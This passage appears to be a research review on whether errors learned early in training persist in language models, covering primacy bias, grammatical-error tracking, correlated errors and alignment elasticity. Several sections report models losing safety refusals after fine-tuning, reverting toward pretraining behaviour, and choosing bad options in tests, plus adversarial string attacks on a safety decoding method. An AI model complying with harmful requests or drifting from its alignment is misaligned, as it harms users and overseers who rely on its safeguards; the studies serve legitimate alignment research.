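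Unlike correcting an ordinary false belief, learning that a picture showed a 3 never directly contradicted its random label, because the network gave the two labels through separate outputs. The harm therefore can't come from a simple clash between answers and must come from the hidden layers that both tasks share. But the separate outputs also make the experiment a less direct model of the 450, which the correct temperature has to replace. Liu and colleagues' experiment is closer in that respect, because their later labels contradicted the early ones for the same photographs.

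The separate output also makes it harder to tell how completely the networks had forgotten the early labels. The second phase trained that output on new random labels, which may have overwritten the last step in producing the old answers while leaving much of the earlier processing in place. Comparing how fast these networks and fresh ones learn the original labels would help show how much was forgotten.

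### Three sizes of language model

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. This time the early material was useful text from another domain rather than errors. For the first half of training, they trained each model on either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, they trained every model on three parts English to one part of the alternative. The English came from either web pages or a collection of simple stories.

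At all three sizes, the models first trained on other material were substantially worse at predicting English at the end of training. The harm persisted at a billion parameters, although it had almost disappeared in wide image classifiers that were far smaller.

Harwani and Zheng explain this by distinguishing a larger model from one with spare capacity. All their image classifiers had the same task and the same number of updates, so widening them gave them spare capacity. The larger language models were trained on more text, which was meant to keep capacity short at every size. On this view, a billion parameters can be plenty for one training set and too few for another. Developers usually increase the amount of data along with the size of the model, so a new generation may have no more spare capacity than the last.

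Other research gives some support to this distinction. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained language models of several sizes on the same text, either in random order or sorted by linguistic difficulty. The order affected training stability, but less in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a possible reason why spare capacity matters. In a small model, updates from common tasks undo what the model has just learned about a rare task before that task appears again. A larger model keeps more of that learning and can build on it. The same mechanism might also help a large model keep an error about something it rarely encounters, so spare capacity could reduce the harm from early errors but make them last longer.

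However, the language-model runs are weak evidence about capacity. The models that started with English spent 87.5% of their updates on English, while the others spent 37.5%, so some of the difference in their final results must come from how much English they had read, not when they read it. The image experiments had a similar imbalance, with shares of 80% and 60%, but the widest networks did equally well with either share. The second phase of those experiments was also four times as long as the first, whereas the two halves of the language-model training were equally long. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was largely sufficient for the models to converge, but the amounts of text make this doubtful. Their largest model processed about 1.4 billion bytes in all, while Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave even their 5-million-parameter model five billion tokens for a single language in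 each cycle.

The larger models probably also had more spare capacity than the small one. From the smallest to the largest, the number of parameters grew tenfold but the amount of text grew less than fivefold, so the text per parameter fell from about 2.9 bytes to 1.4. The billion-parameter model's persistent disadvantage in English may mostly reflect training on less English. A clearer test would train all three sizes on the same text, with equal amounts of English for each pair of models, and change only the order of the text.

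### Exposure Therapy

If early material takes up capacity that later material will need, one remedy is to show the model a little of the later material from the start. Harwani and Zheng call this *Exposure Therapy*. They choose a fixed sample of the later data, the *exposure set*. At each step, with a probability called the *exposure rate*, the model trains on this sample instead of its scheduled batch. The sample also stays in the later training data. The method therefore needs no extra data or updates.

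The first experiments used small language models that classified texts, such as restaurant reviews. For each model size, the researchers looked for the lowest exposure rate that restored 90% of the accuracy of a model trained on the target task first. The models with the least capacity needed a rate of 20% to 30%, while the largest needed very little or none.

The experiments on larger language models used an exposure rate of 30%, with 10% of the English text as the exposure set. Exposure continued through both halves of training. At a billion parameters, it improved how well the models predicted English with all four kinds of early material and both sources of English, though they still predicted it less well than models that had started with English. It also improved the models' average performance on English and the early material together. Results at the two smaller sizes were similar.

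The exposure also changed how much English the models read in total:

| Training | English in the first half | English in the second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other material first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other material first, with Exposure Therapy | about 30% | about 82.5% | about 56% |

So the treated models were trained on 50% more English than the untreated ones. This alone could explain at least part of their improvement in English. It might also explain their better average score, because the test weighted English and the early material equally and the treated models were trained on more nearly equal amounts of the two. To show that early exposure to English reserves capacity, as Harwani and Zheng propose, an experiment would have to compare early exposure with the same amount of extra English added only in the second half of training.

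Developers usually train on general English first and specialised material later, so Harwani and Zheng also tested that order. Exposure Therapy still generally helped the models learn code, mathematics, German or Finnish in the second half. In one version with 100-million-parameter models, they removed English from the scheduled training in the second half, so nothing kept reinforcing the early material. Exposure Therapy then did little for code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish, and the models forgot less of their English.

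## Tracking errors across training checkpoints and model sizes

In the experiments on early training, researchers chose what the network learned first. They can also save checkpoints during an ordinary training run and give each one the same test to see which errors disappear. The most direct study of this kind found that a small language model got about a third of the grammatical contrasts in its test wrong early on and still got them wrong at the end. But a shortage of correcting evidence could explain many of these errors at least as well as entrenchment does.

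### Grammatical errors in a small model

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model with the 12-layer design of OPT-125M, the smallest in a family of language models from Meta. Its training text was the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words meant to be closer to what a child encounters than the usual web text. They tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 classes of grammatical contrast and 1,000 pairs of sentences in each. One sentence of each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. The model should find the grammatical one less surprising, which means giving it a lower *perplexity*:

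perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the words in the sentence)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. For each class, Manna and colleagues summed the perplexities of the good sentences and the bad sentences separately, then took the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. They averaged this gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%, and sorted the classes by which sentences the model preferred.

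| Early preference | Late preference | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

The model kept every preference it had got right early, but 24 of its 33 early errors lasted. One passage of the paper gives 33 classes as right throughout, but the total of 67 requires 34.

Manna and colleagues also estimated when the model began to separate good sentences from bad, by finding the checkpoint where the average gap before and the average gap after differed most. This change point came on average at step 5,542 of 30,800 for the lasting errors and step 7,351 for the lasting right preferences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the errors that the model later corrected, it averaged step 20,367. They conclude that many right preferences and a fair number of wrong ones become entrenched during a formative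 period that ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. However, with a second method, the average change point fell between about steps 6,200 and 7,000 for all three groups, including the errors that the model corrected late.

Adding up perplexities also lets a few very surprising sentences determine the result for a class. Suppose three good sentences have perplexities of 50, 50 and 2,000, and their bad partners have 100, 100 and 1,000. The model is right about two of the three pairs, but the class counts as wrong because the good sentences have a higher total perplexity (2,100) than the bad ones (1,200).

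### Misleading word pairs

One of the 24 classes includes this pair:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to. (good)
- Patrick is about to talk to. (bad)

The second sentence is bad because it leaves out whom Patrick is about to talk to. To detect this, a model has to connect "about" with the gap at the end of the sentence. But in a large corpus of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating", while "to" follows "irritating" only about three times as often as it follows "about". The other pairs of neighbouring words are the same in both sentences, so a model that used only the previous word would give the bad sentence roughly 200 times the probability of the good one (649 divided by 3). To pass the test, a model has to assign the full stop after "talk to" a probability more than 200 times lower in the bad sentence than in the good one.

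Manna and colleagues' *Bigram Hypothesis* is that a network early in training behaves much like a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. If word-pair frequencies make the bad sentences more probable at that stage, the error persists because the pressure to correct it is weak and comes late.

They planned to test this quantitatively with a bigram model built from the same 100 million words, but the evidence in the paper is their own reading of the test classes. They judged that 14 of the 24 lasting errors were useful tests of the hypothesis and that 12 of these fitted it. Of the classes the model got right throughout, they judged that 30 were useful tests and that all 30 fitted. They knew which classes the model had got wrong when they made these judgements, so hindsight may have made the fit look better than it was.

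The other ten of the 24 are weak evidence. In five, the model barely distinguished the good sentences from the bad, and in one of those the error was corrected before training ended. In the other five, the sentences also differ in ways unrelated to the rule. For example, one pair sets "Robert has saluted" against the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to", but "gone to" is a much more common phrase than "has saluted".

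If word pairs predict 42 of the 44 useful results, and those results hold at the end of training, the hypothesis may fit so well because the model never got far beyond word pairs. The model would then be undertrained rather than stuck. It trained on only about a billion tokens, counting repeats. The paper also lists a warm-up of 32,000 steps, during which the step size rises to its full value. If that figure is right, the step size was still rising when training stopped.

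Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Larger models moved further away from the short sequences. But the early bias toward common words, though weaker, persisted even in the larger models, which still gave these words more probability than the preceding four words would justify.

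### The same contrasts in larger models

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) compared models of very different sizes on BLiMP. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models got right, where guessing would give 50%. Both separate classes are among Manna and colleagues' 24 lasting errors.

| Model | Training text | All 67 classes | Scope of "only" | Reflexives |
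|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 100 million tokens | 74.8 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10 billion tokens | 80.1 | 57.8 | 36.2 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | trillions | 81.5 | 63.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | over 15 trillion | 83.4 | 61.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | over 15 trillion | 84.2 | 63.8 | 49.6 |

The class on "only" has pairs like the grammatical "Only the students who Ann taught ever complained" and the ungrammatical "The students who only Ann taught ever complained". After the smallest training run, GPT-2 strongly preferred the ungrammatical sentences, but training on a hundred times more text reversed that preference. In the class on reflexives, the model should prefer "It's herself who Karen criticised" to "It's herself who criticised Karen". More text did not help GPT-2 there, and Llama-3 70B scored no better than chance. It might have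 no clear preference within each pair, or it might consistently prefer the wrong sentence in half of them. During the longer GPT-2 run, accuracy on this class rose and then fell, so later training can also make a grammatical preference worse.

Developers trained these models separately, so the difficulty they share must come from something in the training text or the test. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the cause was missing evidence. They retrained GPT-2 after replacing 1% of its 100 million training tokens with invented documents that contained about 3,000 good sentences of one class. Accuracy improved in eight of the nine worst classes, while the ninth, a class on reflexives, stayed slightly below 50%. In another class on reflexives, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and training on about 30 example sentences 20 times each was enough to reach 72.3%. Adding other invented text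 had far less effect.

So a small network can learn most of these rules, but ordinary text seems to contain too little that would teach them. For many of these classes, the model may have received almost no correcting evidence, in which case its errors are not entrenched. But the extra sentences were in the training data from the start, so the experiment shows how to prevent the errors, not how hard they are to remove. Manna and colleagues' claim could be tested by giving one model the 30 sentences before step 5,000 and another model the same sentences after step 7,000. If the late sentences worked much less well, the model would have been stuck with its errors.

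Performance depends on more than the amount of training text. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the best models trained on the challenge's small corpora beat the far larger Llama 2 by a wide margin on *island effects*, the limits on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about.

A study's results also depend on how far into training it follows a model. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) examined 705 checkpoints of models trained on 3 billion tokens. Accuracy on most grammatical phenomena hardly changed over the first 100 million tokens and then rose sharply. On several phenomena, accuracy dipped before recovering, so a study that ended during the dip would have recorded an error that soon disappeared.

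### Errors that grow before they disappear

Some errors become more common as a model improves, then less common as it improves further. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in Meta's original OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They first needed texts that small models assign higher probability to than large ones do. The large models were better at predicting even texts with random words inserted and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so the researchers generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's word probabilities from those of the smallest model. The generated text was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great".

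Xia and colleagues found that every model they followed at first assigned increasing probability to fluent nonsense. This probability later fell in the larger models but not in the smallest, so the early tendency did not become entrenched in the larger models. The texts came from a comparison of two particular models, which could have created the difference between large and small models, but models of intermediate size and models from another family showed the same pattern. OPT models of different sizes also made similar predictions once they had reached the same overall perplexity. The smallest model may therefore have stalled because it never became good enough at prediction, rather than because its early errors were harder to correct.

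Comparisons of finished models show a similar rise and fall. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model must write a version of the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy". A model must have memorized the quotation to wrongly end it with "fonder", so a weak model can do better than a moderately good one. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again in the largest model. The paper's explanation is that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which medium-sized models can do and only very large ones can ignore.

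Performance did not recover on every task. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's own paper, reports that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Memo Trap and two other tasks. Where performance did recover at the largest size, only checkpoints from that model's training could show whether it had ever made the error itself.

### Popular falsehoods

The best-known errors that became more common with model size were popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from the early 2020s, includes questions such as what to take for a viral infection, where "a full course of antibiotics" is a tempting wrong answer. Larger models of that time were more likely to give the misconception instead of the true answer.

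Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found that accuracy on some tasks also falls during training. They tested eight open Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Accuracy on both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell as training went on, generally faster in larger models. The same pattern appeared in three of the ten Inverse Scaling Prize tasks they tested, including Memo Trap.

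This is almost the reverse of what Manna and colleagues observed. The Pythia models acquired the misconceptions gradually, as they got better at predicting text in which people repeat them. The misconceptions count as early errors only in the sense that they come before post-training, which the Pythia models did not undergo. The results therefore cannot show whether such errors survive when developers go on to train a model to answer questions correctly.

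Some researchers still find questions on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 such problems out of 1,485. On those 115, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1%, while models with at least 70 billion averaged 41.5%. But the paper selected these problems because the smaller models scored higher on them, so part of the gap comes from the selection.

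Other errors disappear between one model and the next. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that leading models misread rules with chains of exceptions. In a later retest, GPT-5.4 answered all 74 scenarios in one set correctly. The source is weak because it promotes a rule-checking tool as the alternative to language models. Still, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on another set rose from 89.7% to 98.5% in about a month under the same model name. An error can therefore disappear from a test without anyone outside the company knowing whether further training removed it.

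The errors that remain in strong models tend to be harder to recognise than the advice about antibiotics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 difficult science questions. In six cases, all four agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of these answers were right but in an unexpected format. The other four came from all the models applying the same convention or rule of thumb, such as an unsuitable modelling assumption. On 530 mathematics problems, the four models were never unanimously wrong.

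### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

If different companies' models repeatedly give the same wrong answers, they may all have learned something false early in pretraining, from largely the same web pages. Two large studies in 2025 measured how much different models' mistakes resemble each other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, whereas picking at random among three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average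 agreed with others about 5 percentage points more often, while being from the same company raised agreement by 2 points.

Even unrelated models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 75% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last, two unrelated models that both get it wrong will choose the same option about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using all the other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are, and counting only the agreement beyond what that estimate predicts.

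Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy instead:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Take two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions. They should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 of the questions by both being right, and on 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 by picking the same wrong option, or 81.3% in all. If they are both right on 86% and give the same wrong answer on 6%, they actually agree on 92%, and their similarity is 0.57. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also registers differences in confidence.)

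Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so Goel and colleagues do not think difficulty explains the trend, and they leave its cause open.

Newer models show the pattern too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, compared with only 0.07 between those of a leading model and a weaker open one. Adjusting for how difficult the weaker models found each item made little difference, though the adjustment would miss questions that mislead only strong models. Pairwise correlations can also understate how often models fail together. In *When Does Combining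 Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 0.1%.

Some of these shared mistakes come from wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how wrong keys pass from one benchmark into others built from it, including errors from MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests that Goel and colleagues used. Wrong keys make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. Those questions would account for about 6% of the apparent errors of a model that makes 300 real mistakes, but half those of a model that makes 20, and every other good model would be marked wrong on the same 20 questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a likely example of a wrong key. Every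 model in the study answered D to a science question whose listed answer was B.

Even real shared mistakes may not have arisen early in training, and none of these comparisons tracked when a model acquired an error or how later training affected it. Models trained on the same text can become similar without any early error being locked in. When Michaelov and colleagues trained three different kinds of network on the same text in the same order, the correlation between their word predictions was at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even as those predictions kept changing in later stages. Models can also share mistakes because developers trained one on another's outputs. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from post-training rather than from what the models learned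 at the start.

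## Whether fine-tuning removes what a model learned earlier

Pretraining corrects an error only if the text happens to contradict that error, whereas in fine-tuning a developer can choose the correction and train the model on it directly. This usually changes the model's answers, and it often destroys other things the model had learned. But some earlier learning persists without showing in the model's answers and reappears with further training. Experimental results conflict on whether learning something early makes it more likely to survive, and nearly all the experiments were on behaviour that developers want to keep.

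### Forgetting is the normal outcome

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. It still happens in language models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained several chat models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Before the chemistry training, about 2% of the harmful requests in one test succeeded. Afterwards, 20% to 60% did, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, the rate stayed at about 2%.

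Forgetting can also happen within a single round of fine-tuning. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on several datasets one after another and found that the models did worst on whatever had come first. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the wording matched the reference answers, the models scored 0.61 on the last tenth of the data but only 0.41 on the first tenth. The score for the first tenth rose to 0.53 when the researchers shuffled the data and repeated examples from any dataset on which accuracy was falling.

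So a model doesn't retain something just because it learned it early. If it still answers 450 after a lot of later training, there must be another reason. The later data may never have addressed that answer, other text may have kept reinforcing it, or the network may have stored it in a way that later training did not disturb.

### What relearning can reveal

A model that no longer answers 450 may have lost the answer or only stopped giving it. The smallest network with a hidden layer shows why relearning can tell these apart. It has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its preference for 450 is their product:

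preference for 450 = a × b

Two such networks can both stop preferring 450 but have different weights. Suppose *b* has fallen to 0 in the first while *a* is still 1, and both weights have fallen to 0.01 in the second. An ordinary test would find almost no difference between the networks, since the products of their weights are 0 and 0.0001. But if both are trained to bring the preference back to 1, with a step size of 0.1, the first gets halfway back in 6 steps and the second takes 48. This is because each step changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error. If both weights in a network were exactly 0, training would never change them.

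In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, most of the dropped rules came back quickly, like the preference in the first network. For the rules that came back slowly, fine-tuning may have pushed a weight like *b* below zero, so relearning had to undo that first, even though *a* was intact.

### Whether confident false answers resist correction

Xue and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models on the examples used to fine-tune them. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it five times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model never chose the right option. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned, even though training had converged. Some of these failures may come from the change of format, since a model can learn to write an answer and still fail to pick it from a list.

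One of their explanations is that the model already held a different answer. They define a *high-confidence error* as an answer *y* to a question *x* for which

P(y | x) > T and y ≠ the answer in the fine-tuning data

Here P is the probability that the model gives to its answer before fine-tuning, and T is a threshold chosen in advance. They write that such errors tend to resist correction. Their breakdown of the unlearned examples, however, gives conflict with earlier knowledge the smallest share of the five causes they name:

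| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The model lacked the background knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later fine-tuning data overwrote the example | 17.4% |
| Too little training | 14.6% |
| The fine-tuning data contradicted itself | 14.1% |
| The example conflicted with what the model already knew | 13.2% |
| Not accounted for | 22.0% |

If these shares hold for all the unlearned examples, only about 2% of the training examples (13.2% of 15.3%) went unlearned because they conflicted with earlier knowledge.

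The 13.2% consists of unlearned examples that Xue and colleagues classed as conflicts because the model's probabilities for the possible answers changed a lot during fine-tuning. They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and set the cut-off at 0.3. An error that the model kept with exactly its old confidence would have a divergence of 0 and be excluded, so even the 13.2% is not a count of stubborn errors.

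Confident errors can resist correction even though supervised learning gives them the largest corrections, because they can also need more corrections to overturn. In one set of tests, Xue and colleagues' standard fine-tuning run went through the data only twice. In the two-answer example, two corrections overturn an error given 60% probability but lower one given 99% only to 93%. The confident error looks stuck, although its log-odds have fallen almost twice as far (by about 1.96, compared with 1.05).

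Researchers could test whether confident errors resist correction by sorting a model's errors by confidence, giving each the same number of corrections, and measuring how far each correction moves the log-odds. If confident errors do resist correction, their log-odds would move less than the arithmetic predicts. Xue and colleagues did not compare confident errors with low-confidence ones in this way, so their results do not settle the disagreement.

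As a remedy, they continued pretraining the models on reliable text about the disputed subjects before fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of conflicts for all four models on all four datasets they tried. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, for example, the rate fell from 12.3% to 8.8%. So more evidence corrected at least some of these errors. But when the researchers applied the same treatment to another model, OLMo 2, its performance fell on every general test they report, by between 1.2% and 8.1%.

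An older result suggests that the difficulty of changing a model's answer depends partly on the new answer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) studied methods for editing single answers in models with about 100 million parameters. Earlier researchers had tested such methods by changing an answer to another that the model was already likely to give. Hase and colleagues instead replaced wrong answers with right ones, and found this harder.

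A likely reason is that a plausible alternative starts closer in probability to the model's current answer. Suppose a model gives 450 a probability of 99%, 425 a probability of 0.9% and 350 a probability of 0.001%. The log-odds of 450 over 425 are 4.7, while those of 450 over 350 are 11.5. Hase and colleagues also found that when they edited one answer, the other answers that changed were mostly ones that had been wrong to begin with. This suggests that wrong answers were often less stable than right ones in those small models.

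### Elasticity

Further training can also undo a correction that had succeeded. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, introduced the term elasticity for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour, and they offer a theorem to explain it. They treat the model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. The theorem involves three sets of data. D₁ is the large pretraining set, D₂ is the much smaller fine-tuning set, and D₃ is a still smaller set that disturbs the model afterwards. Two ratios matter:

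k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

l = size of D₃ / size of D₂

Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the model's normalised compression rates for D₁ and D₂, where a higher rate means a worse fit. When k is very large and l is very small, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

The symbol Θ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. As the disturbing set grows, the model gets worse at both of the other sets, but it gets worse at the fine-tuning data roughly k times as fast. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning set, k is 1,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weak one stretches much further. (They treat a higher rate as a worse fit, although the definition they print would make it a better one.)

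The theorem assumes that each set follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. It also assumes that the model trains on all three sets together, so the pretraining data dominate because there are more of them, regardless of which set came first. In practice, developers usually fine-tune after pretraining and without most of the pretraining data, and catastrophic forgetting can occur under those conditions.

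In the cake temperature example, only a small part of the pretraining text gives 450, and the rest gives the correct temperature, 350. This kind of elasticity should therefore make a model fine-tuned to answer 450 drift back towards 350. Elasticity would preserve an error only if most of the relevant pretraining text supported it, as may be the case for some popular misconceptions.

Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. The first tested *resistance*, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned a model, saved it at three points, and collected answers from each saved copy. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The two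 directions aren't directly comparable, because the later copies had already trained on more of the data and the target texts differed.

Ji and colleagues also tested *rebound*, the speed at which a fine-tuned model falls back toward its pretrained state. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models with more positive training scored higher at first but lower after the negative training. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained state.

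But the scores measured only how positive or how safe the outputs were, not how close the model had come to its state before fine-tuning. Training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model to write film reviews, and this skill should make negative reviews easier to learn. The positivity score could therefore fall quickly because the model learns the new material quickly, even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

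The same doubt applies to the results on model size. When Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as the amount of training data increased. The TinyLlama result fits the theorem, because more pretraining data means a larger k. But model size does not appear in the theorem's formula, and larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything new. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the larger models also learn an unrelated behaviour faster by the same margin. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of the effect of size to future work.

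Harwani and Zheng's finding that primacy bias falls as networks get wider is compatible with this. They measured how well a network learned a new task after a bad start, whereas Ji and colleagues measured how readily a model lost its latest training when someone disturbed it. A larger, more capable model could therefore be easier to correct but also more likely to lose the correction. It might learn 350 without difficulty, keep most of what produced its earlier answer, and go back to that answer after a little more training.

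### Early exposure and later forgetting

Elasticity depends on the amount of data, but when the model sees that data may matter too. Feng and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of music text, moving some of it into pretraining helped a model keep its knowledge of music through later chemistry training. In another experiment, they varied how much of the music text they mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it, and then trained every model on the full set until it stopped improving. The models then predicted music text about equally well, but after the chemistry training, those that had seen more of it during pretraining had forgotten less. The models already differed before the chemistry training, but testing them on music at that point would not have shown it.

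These models had 135 million parameters. The benefit also appeared with other combinations of music, chemistry and instruction-following data, and in most tests of billion-parameter models. The exception was a billion-parameter model that learned to follow instructions from a dataset called FLAN. Early exposure did not noticeably help it keep this skill while it learned about music.

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network, the kind that theorists also use to study critical periods. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and the weakest ones may stay near zero. Some patterns appear only in the music text. If that text makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, and such a pattern has strength β within it, the pattern's effective strength during pretraining is

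α × β

Without early exposure, α is 0 and the network never develops a feature for the pattern. Post-training on music can't create one either, for the same reason that the two-weight network's weights can't change when both are 0. The network can therefore improve at music only by altering features it also uses for other text, and chemistry training then alters them again. With early exposure, the network has separate features for music. Chemistry text never activates them, so training on it doesn't change them.

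This account predicts that early learning survives later data on other subjects, not that it survives correction. Pages that give the cake temperature as 350 concern the same question as the false 450, and they would change the same features. The account therefore gives no reason to expect the false temperature to survive those pages. An early error about an obscure subject might survive if the later data never mention that subject.

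Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in a finished model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took 50,000 examples from its fine-tuning data and measured how well the model had predicted each one before that fine-tuning. They then trained the fine-tuned model on chemistry. It forgot examples that were already familiar after pretraining about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, even when it had predicted both equally well before the chemistry training.

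This result comes closest of these to testing whether confident learning lasts, because familiar texts are those the pretrained model already gave a high probability. But less of the model's success on those examples came from fine-tuning, so less of it could be lost when the chemistry text disturbed that fine-tuning. The chemistry text was also not meant to contradict the examples, so the result shows how familiar material survives interference. A familiar error might still give way to a direct correction.

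### When to introduce safety data

Sam and colleagues began safety training after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining and got mixed results. If early learning always lasted longer, the earliest start should have worked best. The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. Before safety training began, the models trained only on text that a classifier had labelled safe. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens.

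With ordinary sampling of answers, models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the best start was around 20%. An early start worked better with SafeBeam, a method in which the model drafts several continuations at once and the program drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to a tag marking harmful text. Starting at 0% gave the model the most practice with that tag. But when the researchers attacked the models with optimised strings of characters, SafeBeam worked better in models that had started at 20% or 60%.

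Under ordinary sampling, the later starts did better even though they gave the models less safety material, so the amount of material can't easily explain the result. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. They suggest, but did not test, that a model may learn shallow rules about safety if it is trained on the subject before it has learned language well. Their results show that the best time to introduce material can depend on how one later measures its effect.

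### A small late dose and a large early one

Tice and colleagues tested much larger differences in dose. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on invented documents in which AI systems face a tempting bad option and choose the good one. One model received about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout its training before post-training, while another received about 500 million, all in a short extra stage at the end.

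The late dose had the larger effect at first. After identical post-training, however, the model with documents throughout chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, and the model with the late dose chose it 15.2% of the time. The order reversed, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment with a fixed amount of music text. But the difference is only two percentage points, and the model that did better had read about ten times as many of the documents. The more useful result for a developer is that adding about a tenth of the material at the end worked almost as well.

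Minder and colleagues kept the amount the same and found a much larger advantage for starting early. They wrote a list of values (a "constitution") and had another model write short first-person comments judging about a tenth of the pretraining documents by those values. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same comments only in the final stage. The late model saw the commented documents a second time, but on that pass it trained only on the comments. All the models then went through the same post-training, which taught them to answer in a similar voice.

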